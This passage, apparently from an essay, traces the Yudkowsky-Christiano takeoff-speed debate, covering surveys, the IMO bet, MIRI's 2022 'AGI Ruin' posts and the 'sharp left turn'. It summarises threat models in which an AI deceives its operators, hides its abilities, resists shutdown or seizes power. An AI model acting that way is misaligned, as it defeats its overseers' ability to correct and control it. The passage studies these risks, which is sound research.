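These remarks confirm that Yudkowsky's silence did not mean he agreed with Christiano. They also add a reason for it that Bensinger had not given in 2019, when he said that MIRI's researchers lacked the time to reply. By 2021, at least, Yudkowsky doubted that replying would do any good. He did not say how long he had felt this way.

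His account only partly supports the idea that the slow-takeoff view won by default. He thought readers accepted it when nobody answered it, but he expected them to keep accepting it even if he did. His account is also poor evidence of why people agreed with Christiano. He thought they found the essay comforting, but one reader who reported a change of mind in 2018 had pointed to a specific argument, the one about chimpanzees.

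### The reader survey

The published debate allowed a small test of Yudkowsky's belief that replying was useless. Rafael Harth, whose survey *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* mentions, asked readers in the comments to rate their views before and after reading the transcript. On the scale, 1 meant full agreement with Christiano and 9 full agreement with Yudkowsky. Thirty-five people answered:

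| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | 6.06 |
| Median | 5 | 7 |

At face value, Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. The average reader moved towards him by about a tenth of the scale. The two-point change in the median looks more impressive, but with 35 answers the median is one person's rating.

The survey has serious weaknesses. People chose whether to take part, and those who finished a very long chat log and then read the comments were probably more interested in MIRI's views than most people in the field. They gave the "before" rating from memory after reading, so anyone who felt the transcript had affected them could have exaggerated the change. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody asked the same readers again a few months later.

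The transcript also tested the two positions unevenly. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky made many arguments and Christiano almost none, because by the time Christiano arrived they were mostly looking for something to bet on. People often move towards whatever they have just read, and a survey under *Takeoff speeds* in 2018 might well have found a similar shift towards Christiano's position. If so, the side that keeps writing has an advantage that doesn't depend on the quality of its arguments, and MIRI had given up that advantage for years.

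Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved the same way. Their estimate of the chance that the world would meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff fell by about 4 percent after the debate, according to Alexander. The forecast still favored Christiano's prediction, at 69 percent, when Alexander wrote. Metaculus users are a different group from Harth's respondents, but their forecast could have changed for other reasons.

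Several readers were unimpressed. One had hoped for solid, well-explained rebuttals and thought Yudkowsky came across as angry and uncharitable. Another suspected he was avoiding bets and making his theory impossible to refute. A third, who agreed with Yudkowsky more than with Christiano, found little new and thought he could write a far more convincing response with more effort.

Another reader explained that someone who had already assumed MIRI had strong unpublished reasons might find the transcript fairly persuasive and still become less confident in fast takeoff, because they had expected a better argument. The reader suspected that most people instead move towards the thesis of whatever they read. For anyone who does compare an argument with what they expected, MIRI's long silence may have protected its reputation for having a good answer.

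Other readers did learn from the debate. One said they now understood Yudkowsky's perspective much better, including why regulation might keep AI progress from showing up in economic statistics. They added that they could have learned much of this from his 2013 report, which nobody seemed to have connected with Christiano's essay.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found the bet they had been looking for in the comments under the transcript. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if AI made headlines by proving difficult theorems in 2023 and then won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1 percent. He gave less than a 4 percent chance of one by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent.

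Christiano then looked through old Olympiad papers and noticed how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He raised his estimate for an AI winning gold to 8 percent and kept his estimate for an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent. In early 2022, he recorded the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025.

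AI reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, but the bet required gold. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* covers the July 2025 announcement that an experimental OpenAI language model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's problems, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. There was some confusion about whether the bet's deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. Christiano said on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he hoped to settle the bet based on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, which meant Yudkowsky had won the bet.

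The bet was weak evidence about the two men's judgment. Yudkowsky had thought the outcome twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should double the odds in his favor, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky by 67 to 33, and one who had favored Christiano by 80 to 20 should still favor him by 67 to 33. Moving a reader from ten to one for Christiano to ten to one for Yudkowsky would take about seven independent wins of this size. Yudkowsky had also given a gold medal only a 16 percent chance, so he thought it probably wouldn't happen.

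The connection with takeoff is looser still. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, but he also called the bet mainly a test of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. Little money had gone into automated theorem proving, so a surprise there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth where investment is heavy. Someone who expected AI to improve very quickly but without jumps would also have taken Yudkowsky's side. The progress from silver one year to gold the next also looks fairly gradual.

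Before the result, some commenters had worried that a program could win gold by using specialized methods to solve geometry problems and inequalities, which would be weak evidence about AI in general. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the company had not relied on a narrow method built for the task. The result is therefore better evidence that general AI was advancing faster than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show whether the advance was sudden.

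Christiano would have preferred a larger collection of bets. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Christiano could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world.

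## The 2022 statements that survival was unlikely

In 2022 MIRI's leaders wrote more about their general views than they had in years, and in a much bleaker tone. Between April and July, Yudkowsky and Soares published four widely read posts on why they thought humanity would probably not survive AGI. If silence had weakened the fast-takeoff view, these posts should have helped it recover. But they could also have weakened it further, because they gave readers little they could do about the danger.

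### Death with dignity

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. According to a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, the only April Fools' jokes in the post were its title and a closing answer that invited readers to treat the whole post as a joke.

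Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had failed to solve alignment and that Christiano's proposals were too complicated to work in time. He thought that Chris Olah's research on the inner workings of neural networks would at best produce an uncertain warning. In his scenario, someone at an AI company might notice that a system could be planning to deceive its operators. Nobody would know what to do about it, and the managers would carry on because the evidence was ambiguous and their competitors were close behind. If they stopped, another company would destroy the world about a year later.

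Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. A warning that people see and ignore fits a slow takeoff better than a sudden leap, and his argument depends mainly on competition between companies and on how little time is left to solve alignment. A slow takeoff might provide more time, but he didn't expect people to use it well.

Yudkowsky measured "dignity" in log odds of survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. One more bit raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent, but raises a 0.1 percent chance only to about 0.2 percent. Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance was so close to zero that even an excellent project would hardly raise it, so he suggested that people take pride in the bits they added.

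He had a practical reason for this too. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be through unexpected luck, and that people who had kept working on the real problem would be best placed to use it. He therefore told readers not to base plans on convenient assumptions or lie about the odds. He also said he was taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard.

### The list of lethalities

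In June Yudkowsky followed this with *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about why AGI would kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, a powerful AGI that did one sufficiently important job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without one, he argued, they would have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they ran a system able to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake.

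Takeoff speed matters most in two of the points. In the first, Yudkowsky observed that AlphaZero had passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, so people shouldn't count on having time to react to AGI. In point 15, he predicted that a sharp gain in ability would break many safety measures at once. He supported this with the comparison to evolution that Soares had used in 2018. He added that human behavior still served the spread of genes after people took up farming, and stopped doing so only when contraception and other technology arrived very quickly by evolution's standards.

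Most of the other points would still matter in a slow takeoff:

| Yudkowsky's claim | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|
| A sharp gain in ability breaks many safety measures at once | Much weaker, since developers can repair them one at a time |
| A mistake with the first system able to kill everyone is final | Stands, but people get more practice on weaker systems |
| Training does not reliably give an AI the goal its makers chose | Stands |
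| Nobody can tell from an AI's internal numbers what it is planning | Stands at first, but researchers have longer to learn how |
| Other developers will soon be able to build equally dangerous AI | Stands, and rivals may be even closer behind |

The value of practice on weaker systems also depends on whether they have the same faults as stronger ones, which Yudkowsky doubted. An AI can't deceive its operators until it is clever enough to try, and he guessed that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after that point. If so, researchers could practice for ten years and still not encounter the problems that mattered.

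MIRI continued to treat speed as important. In April 2023, Rob Bensinger condensed the case into ten points in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The first was that an AGI able to do science would probably outperform humans by a huge margin "immediately (or very quickly)".

### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied on June 19 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He acknowledged that he gave no supporting arguments for most of the disagreements. He agreed that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this could happen in an abrupt coup, and that no existing alignment plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision.

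He was also closer to Yudkowsky on speed than the word "slow" suggests. He thought the world would probably go from feeling large effects of AI to being unrecognizable in years rather than decades, with a real chance that it would take only months. In the comments he defined large effects as something like a 10 percent increase in economic output, or the automation of a significant share of office work.

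Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed mainly about what would come first. Yudkowsky often described an AI that designs molecular machines and kills everyone with them. Christiano thought that before such an AI existed, other systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which would weed out any that held back.

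Christiano argued that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research, so rapid self-improvement would not necessarily outpace safety work. This holds only if alignment research is about as easy to automate as AI research. Commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reappraisal by the LessWrong user lc, were still arguing about this. One said that AI had become much better at software engineering than at conceptual alignment research, where answers are harder to check. Another pointed to published successes in automated safety research, which often needs less computing power.

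Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky's arguments mostly weren't available in a form that people could examine carefully. He doubted that Yudkowsky had the energy to write them up, and suggested that others who thought the position was important learn the arguments well enough to write them up instead. He had been asking for a better statement of the fast-takeoff view since 2018.

Several researchers took Christiano's side in the comments. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2021, thought the lack of detail in Yudkowsky's arguments was now a bigger obstacle than other people's failure to understand them. Rohin Shah agreed with almost everything in the reply. Another researcher, who was less reassured, expected the most dangerous AI to come from a different technical approach from the language models of the day, and thought a system able to destroy the world could appear a couple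 of years after that approach became prominent, or even immediately.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, also from mid-2022, Soares described the obstacle he thought almost everyone was ignoring. He expected that at some point one team's AI would start doing well on problems far removed from its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Its good behavior would not carry over to these new problems along with its abilities. Soares called this the "sharp left turn".

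Soares's explanation was that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, so almost any training pushes it towards the same general skills. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its makers want, because those skills are useful for almost any goal. He imagined a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and then concludes that the AI will accept being shut down. Once the AI becomes much more capable, it recognizes that it can't achieve anything after a shutdown, and the training stops working.

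An AI's abilities could generalize further than its alignment whether the change was abrupt or gradual, but an abrupt change would be much harder to correct. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need 13 weeks to find and repair a fault in an AI's goals. If its abilities double every six months, they grow by about 40 percent in that time. If they double every week, they grow more than 8,000-fold. Christiano expected something like the slower case, with developers still training the AI as its intelligence gradually rises. Even then, they could repair only the faults they noticed, and an AI that understood its situation might hide some.

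Unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, Soares did not rely on self-improvement. He wrote that it was one way the turn could happen, but that humans had far outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Not relying on self-improvement removes a disputed step from the argument, but makes it depend even more on human evolution, Soares's only example of general intelligence developing.

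He also admitted that most of the early evidence he expected for the theory was already available, so people who were still skeptical would probably remain so until it was too late. He could imagine changing his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn, but he couldn't say in advance what those levels were. Christiano had complained of much the same problem with Yudkowsky's forecasts.

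Other researchers later broke Soares's idea into parts. Some compared it with a more widely shared account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. They found that both included abilities that generalize widely and humans who fail to intervene, but that only Soares's required the change to be sudden. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes also considered the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes further than abilities. He attributed the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much humans would supervise the AI and how much it would do on its own, and he ended up mostly pessimistic. So people could take Soares's warning seriously without expecting a fast takeoff.

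### Why the posts may have put people off

A newcomer convinced by these posts had no obvious project to join. Asked about MIRI's plans in 2022, a staff member answered that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on. MIRI was looking for people who could produce promising new ideas, which it considered very rare, and for executives who could run large projects mostly on their own. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that reading his list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, since that required the ability to write the list without prompting.

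Soares was more welcoming to new researchers. He thought the technical problem was about as hard as others that science had solved, and hoped they would work on it directly. But in July he went through the plans of about ten researchers in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022) and concluded that nearly all of them avoided the problem. One of the plans he faulted was by Evan Hubinger, who had spent several years on MIRI's staff. Soares thought John Wentworth's work on how minds form concepts did address the problem, but the imaginary Wentworth in the post replied that he was now mostly working on something else.

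Soares called everyone he discussed highly commendable, but Yudkowsky was much harsher about the field. He wrote that it was making no real progress, that its researchers would not recognize progress if it happened, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. One reader complained that most people would conclude they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution, because they weren't Yudkowsky.

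A little evidence suggests that people did hold back. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's reply that he had privately written his own list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin*, and that much of it matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why he hadn't published it, wondered whether people were afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did, and urged them to speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. Marks answered that the main obstacle was the effort of turning private notes into a proper post, though he had also worried about how people would receive a little-known newcomer's opinions.

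Many readers disliked the mood even when they didn't dispute the forecast. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (April 2022), accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and should maximize its log odds of survival. But he found Yudkowsky's framing "demotivating and depressing" and doubted it would help him maximize those odds. A user called AI_WAIFU thought aiming for a dignified death was emotionally the same as giving up. Another reader said the April post had brought them to tears. Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, did not recommend the framing to everyone, because he expected its effects to vary greatly from person to person.

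Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disputed the odds themselves in *Success without dignity* (2023). He thought the outcome could go many different ways, which is when extra effort matters most. On Yudkowsky's own scale, one bit of improvement, a doubling of the odds, raises the chance of survival about 170 times as much from 50 percent as from 0.1 percent.

None of these objections was about takeoff speed. Ladish could reject the mood, and Karnofsky the odds, and either could still expect a fast takeoff. But a newcomer who read about all these ideas in the same few posts might have had trouble telling them apart. By February 2023, someone had written a LessWrong post titled "I don't think MIRI 'gave up'".

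### A large audience

The posts kept MIRI's views visible. The April announcement drew more than 500 comments. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to *AGI Ruin*, including a response from DeepMind's alignment team in August 2022. *AGI Ruin* also prompted Christiano's reply, which had a score of almost 900 on LessWrong. It received a full answer within weeks, whereas Christiano's 2018 essay had gone more than three years before receiving one.

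*AGI Ruin* also reached people who were just entering the field. AI Safety Fundamentals produced an audio version for its students, and two 2024 versions of a reading list for MATS scholars link to the original. Teachers who wanted to present the pessimists' case no longer had to rely on texts from 2014 or earlier.

The gloom gave some readers a reason to start work on the problem. One wrote that the April post, together with a report on an unsolved alignment problem, had made them realize that nobody knew what to do and had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". A user called deepy was wondering whether to leave a well-paid job to look for ways to prevent a catastrophe. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc recalled that young people outside the San Francisco Bay Area had mostly known LessWrong as a place for writers who liked Yudkowsky's older essays, and that they first saw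 all the arguments for doom together in 2022.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, told Yudkowsky that *AGI Ruin* had made him think alignment was easier than he had believed. He had expected a gloomy post and was relieved to find no serious new obstacles in it. Some readers of the 2021 debate had reacted the same way.

It is harder to show that the posts moved people towards policy. One reader of Christiano's reply concluded that if such claims were true, governments or others would have to delay AI research. In December 2022 Katja Grace published "Let's think about slowing down AI", which links to *AGI Ruin*. The link doesn't show that Yudkowsky persuaded her to write the essay, and she had argued for years that sudden progress was unlikely. Pessimism about technical solutions can lead to the same policies whether takeoff is fast or slow. Harlan (2024) reported in *MIRI's April 2024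 Newsletter*, MIRI's first since July 2022, that growing pessimism about alignment had led MIRI, too, to put public communication and policy first.

Some people later lost confidence in Yudkowsky's case for reasons unrelated to its tone. When lc reread *AGI Ruin* in spring 2026, they still agreed with most of it but thought Christiano's predictions had held up better, partly because AI had improved gradually and the sharp gain described in point 15 had not arrived. One commenter objected that the gap between the two men was not huge, and reported that Christiano now gave only a 40 percent chance of a slow takeoff as he defined it. Progress on alignment had also reassured some researchers. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction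 from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

### Hearing a view and working from it

The 2022 posts may have reduced the number of people who chose their work because of the view, but they did not reduce the number who heard it.

In April 2022 Bensinger said that most people working full-time on alignment thought doom was far less likely than Yudkowsky did. Soares's survey of research plans that July gave a similar picture, although he was judging other people's work by his own standard. In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 2023), Vanessa Kosoy treated Christiano and Yudkowsky as representatives of opposite directions in the field. She placed most people in industry's AI safety groups on Christiano's side, and people at MIRI and in the agent foundations community mainly on Yudkowsky's. She divided people by their approach to alignment, not by how fast they expected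 takeoff to be, but her account suggests that a year and a half of attention to the 2022 statements had not brought most of industry's safety researchers over to MIRI's approach.

The posts can't have caused this situation, because it already existed. MIRI's main research programme had failed by 2020, and at least one safety researcher was treating continuous takeoff as a premise in 2019. At most, the posts made the situation harder to reverse. Checking this would require asking people who found *AGI Ruin* convincing what they worked on afterwards. MIRI suggested engineering jobs at Redwood Research to people who did not fit its own openings. Someone who read *AGI Ruin*, came to expect a fast takeoff and took such a job would not necessarily do research that depended on that view.

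## Who changed their minds and who was new

Several readers of Christiano's 2018 essay reported moving towards his view that takeoff would be gradual. Around 2021, one LessWrong user had the impression that this had gone from a minority view on the site to a majority view, though not an overwhelming one, mainly because of Christiano. The only data the user knew of came from a thread in which readers had entered their own forecasts.

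Essays could have persuaded people, but so could a large study of jumps in past technologies and several years of results from ever larger language models, both of which researchers had by 2020.

### Jumps in past technologies

By 2018 AI Impacts had verified about five substantial jumps in the history of technology. By 2020 it had examined 38 trends, and Katja Grace summarized the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). As in 2018, the team extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. They called a jump large if it exceeded a hundred years, and robust if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

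Nuclear weapons are an example of a sudden jump in progress. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength by weight, which is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, which is about eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, that would have taken roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts (2015), on a page it kept updating until 2021, puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress.

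The ten events that caused large, robust jumps included an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. But the team had mostly chosen trends that looked likely to have them, so it treated its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

Several of these results could support the case for slow takeoff. Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. These averages include smaller and less certain jumps. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years. These results fit Christiano's argument, which depends on progress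 being smooth where people are trying hard to improve something. Grace still listed it as an open question whether more direct effort makes jumps rarer.

Other results fit the fast view better. The Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Airplanes kept getting faster, but none could cross nonstop until 1919, when the speed record for the crossing jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Steady progress in speed and range had produced a sudden change in what people could do. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 also had jumps. This resembles Soares's 2018 prediction that new AI systems would start on much steeper curves.

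Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She was the best-known contributor to the slow side's most thorough evidence, and it moved her slightly towards fast takeoff. A reader who had expected jumps in most technologies could reasonably have moved towards slow takeoff after seeing the same figures.

### Larger language models

Language models gave people a different reason to expect gradual progress. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes smooth, predictable relationships between computing power, data and performance across more than six orders of magnitude. These relationships are power laws, in which a model's error falls as

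error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent, however much the developers were using before. Someone who expected AI to depend on a single missing insight had reason to reconsider when simply making models larger kept working.

A smooth fall in error can still produce a sudden gain in usefulness. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will finish the task about once in 200 attempts, but at 99 percent it will succeed 61 percent of the time. The power laws also describe models that human researchers designed and trained. They don't show how fast progress would be once AI did the research, which is the stage Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about most.

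GPT-3 can't have started the shift, because it appeared in 2020, a year after a safety researcher had said that most of their work already assumed continuous takeoff. Language models may have made people who already assumed this more confident, and may have persuaded others later.

### Interviews with optimistic researchers

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely: Christiano, Shah, Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the alignment researcher Adam Gleave. Asya Bergal wrote in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020) that all five seemed to expect a takeoff without a discontinuity.

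This is weak evidence that people changed their minds, because AI Impacts had chosen the five for their optimism, which was often based on the belief that AI would develop gradually. Hanson, at least, had not changed his mind, since he had argued against a sudden takeoff since 2008.

Their comments about MIRI are more useful. Shah expected that hearing MIRI's reasons for believing in fast takeoff would move him towards that view, though he disagreed with MIRI about so much that it might not. Christiano thought that few machine learning researchers shared or even understood MIRI's intuitions, and that most people in the effective altruism community who had tried hard to understand them had failed. Gleave was bothered that he didn't know why other people had reached different conclusions.

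Hanson gave a harsher explanation for the lack of conversation. He said that once Yudkowsky and others had won funding and recognition, they stopped engaging with their longest-standing critics but still rushed to answer offhand remarks by famous people. Hanson was one of those critics and had reason to feel neglected.

Hanson also observed that more people seemed to have distanced themselves from the sudden takeoff scenario over time, but he had not heard as many other reasons for working on AI safety early. The old argument was that takeoff would be so fast that people could only influence it beforehand. Without that premise, it might be better to wait until researchers know what kind of AI they are dealing with. Hanson's remark could mean that people had been persuaded, but he did not say whether they had changed their views or were newcomers who had never held the old one.

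Others offered new reasons, including Christiano's scenarios of gradual loss of control. In a LessWrong discussion from about the same time, one participant took new arguments as a sign that the old ones had failed, because people with sound arguments would refine them instead of replacing them. Another replied that writing about a problem Bostrom never discussed does not refute Bostrom. As a field grows, people will make new arguments whether or not anyone has abandoned the old ones.

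### What safety researchers reported about themselves

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) provides the best evidence of individual changes of mind. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56 percent) replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of several ways.

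One option, called "Superintelligence", was a fast, local takeoff in which a single AI with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination". The other four named scenarios were two of Christiano's, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. There was also a category for anything else. The median estimate for each named scenario was between 10 and 12.5 percent. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Scott Alexander concluded that people's concerns had "diversified a lot" in the previous few years.

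Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Each respondent was comparing their current view with their own earlier one, so the arrival of newcomers can't by itself explain this result. If respondents remembered correctly, many of them had changed their minds about something.

It is less clear that they had changed their minds about takeoff speed. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents might just have come to think other scenarios would happen first. The estimates assumed that a catastrophe had occurred, so respondents who came to see one scenario as more likely would give the others a smaller share. Suppose a researcher sees a 6 percent chance of the "Superintelligence" scenario and a 2 percent chance of any other AI catastrophe. "Superintelligence" then accounts for 75 percent of the total risk.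 If the researcher reads about war and misuse and raises the 2 percent to 6, the share for "Superintelligence" falls to 50 percent, even though the researcher's view of fast takeoff has not changed.

The 69 percent figure also counts even small reductions and relies on memories that might go back a year or more than a decade. MIRI was on the mailing list, but of the 43 respondents who named an employer, only one worked there.

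### A survey by MIRI's Rob Bensinger

In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI ...". He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (about 38 percent) answered. The averages below come from their individual answers, excluding one person who gave ranges.

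| Employer | Respondents | Too little safety research | AI not doing what people intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 10 | 19% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% |
| Not stated | 16 | 33% | 45% |

The five MIRI staff were far more pessimistic than the other respondents. Without them, the average answer to the first question falls from 30 to 25 percent. But neither question was about takeoff speed, and a person can expect a slow takeoff and still think alignment will probably fail.

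In 2017, after a discussion with a researcher outside MIRI, Bensinger guessed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10 percent to a risk much like the one in the first question of his later survey. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 comparable respondents (58 percent) did so. Bensinger thought the difference at least partly reflected shifts in the field, but also that his original guess might have been wrong. Nobody had asked those researchers in 2017, so there was no measured baseline.

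Comparing Bensinger's results with the earlier survey by Clarke and colleagues would be just as misleading. In that survey, the median estimate of the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10 percent. Nine months later, the median answer to Bensinger's second question was 30 percent, although his question covered fewer kinds of catastrophe. This doesn't show that concern tripled, because about 19 percent of Bensinger's respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 2 percent in the earlier survey. The earlier survey also offered fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, while Bensinger let people write any number.

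Bensinger suspected that pessimists were less likely than optimists to state their views in public. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he suggested that people sound like careful scientists when they call a risk small but worth attention, and like cranks when they call it large. People with unusual views might also avoid stating them because they expect to have to defend them. If he was right, MIRI's silence was part of a wider problem, and a newcomer who judged the field by its publications would have underestimated its number of pessimists.

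### Machine learning researchers

AI Impacts also surveyed machine learning researchers, most of whom did not work on safety. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 it presented them with an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. It asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer fell in the 41 to 60 percent range each time. Opinions varied widely. In the 2016 results, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), each of the five answer options received between 12 and 26 percent of responses.

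The question doesn't distinguish fast takeoff from slow takeoff, because someone who expects growth to accelerate over several years, as Christiano did, could agree with the argument. Another question in the 2016 survey was more informative. Respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty.

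A fast takeoff would presumably bring such an increase within two years, so the typical machine learning researcher already thought a fast takeoff was unlikely in 2016. If AI safety groups recruited researchers like this, the average view in those groups would have moved towards slow takeoff without any new argument.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts drew a fresh sample each time, and half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area for five years or less. Many of them could not have taken part in 2016, so the stable median doesn't show that individuals kept the same views.

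Response rates were also low. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* cited a rate of about 17 percent for an AI Impacts survey, and the rate for the 2023 survey was about 14 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers were concerned the 2023 results were biased towards alarm. Surveys of safety staff have a stronger selection effect, since people who see no danger rarely take such jobs. The same commenter compared relying on them to surveying specialists in the philosophy of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God.

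One result shows how surveys can detect a change of mind without following the same people. In 2022, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date moved to 2047. Suppose that a fifth of the researchers were new that year and nobody else had changed their mind. To move the average by 13 years, the newcomers would have had to expect the milestone about 65 years earlier than everyone else, in 1995. Most of the shift must therefore have come from people revising their forecasts, unless the survey reached a different kind of researcher. Grace and colleagues had added four more publication venues, but found that this made little difference.

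The shift towards slow takeoff took about three years, so we can't rule out turnover among safety researchers as an explanation. A yearly survey of these researchers from 2017 onwards might have detected a sudden change after a particular essay or result.

### Interviews since 2023

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a hard takeoff was likely and one thought it was unlikely. McLean did not discuss every topic with everyone, so the other twelve may have had no opinion or not mentioned one. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, found it very plausible that the crucial transition would take less than a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected it to take several months to a couple of years.

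McLean approached several people at MIRI, but none was available. Many of the people he did interview criticised the organisation, and he acknowledged that having little opportunity to include its side was a serious gap. His list of limitations is the only record of the unsuccessful invitations. Readers who skip it will find criticism of MIRI without a reply, and may get the impression that few experts share its views.

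More recent work has focused on whether AI will automate AI research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) reported interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, about 14 percent of the 182 invited. Their definition of an intelligence explosion required AI to keep improving AI without human help, but did not specify a length of time.

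Seventeen participants described a gradual path from coding assistants to systems that do AI research by themselves, but they disagreed about what would follow. A researcher might therefore expect smooth progress up to automation and an explosion afterwards, which is hard to classify as either a slow or a fast takeoff view. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Field and colleagues could not tell from a single round of interviews whether working at those companies had changed people's minds or whether the companies attracted people who already expected an explosion.

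The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* came closer to measuring persuasion. It asked 111 AI experts how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views, though it covered AI safety concerns in general.

| Survey or interviews | Date | Responses | Asked about takeoff speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
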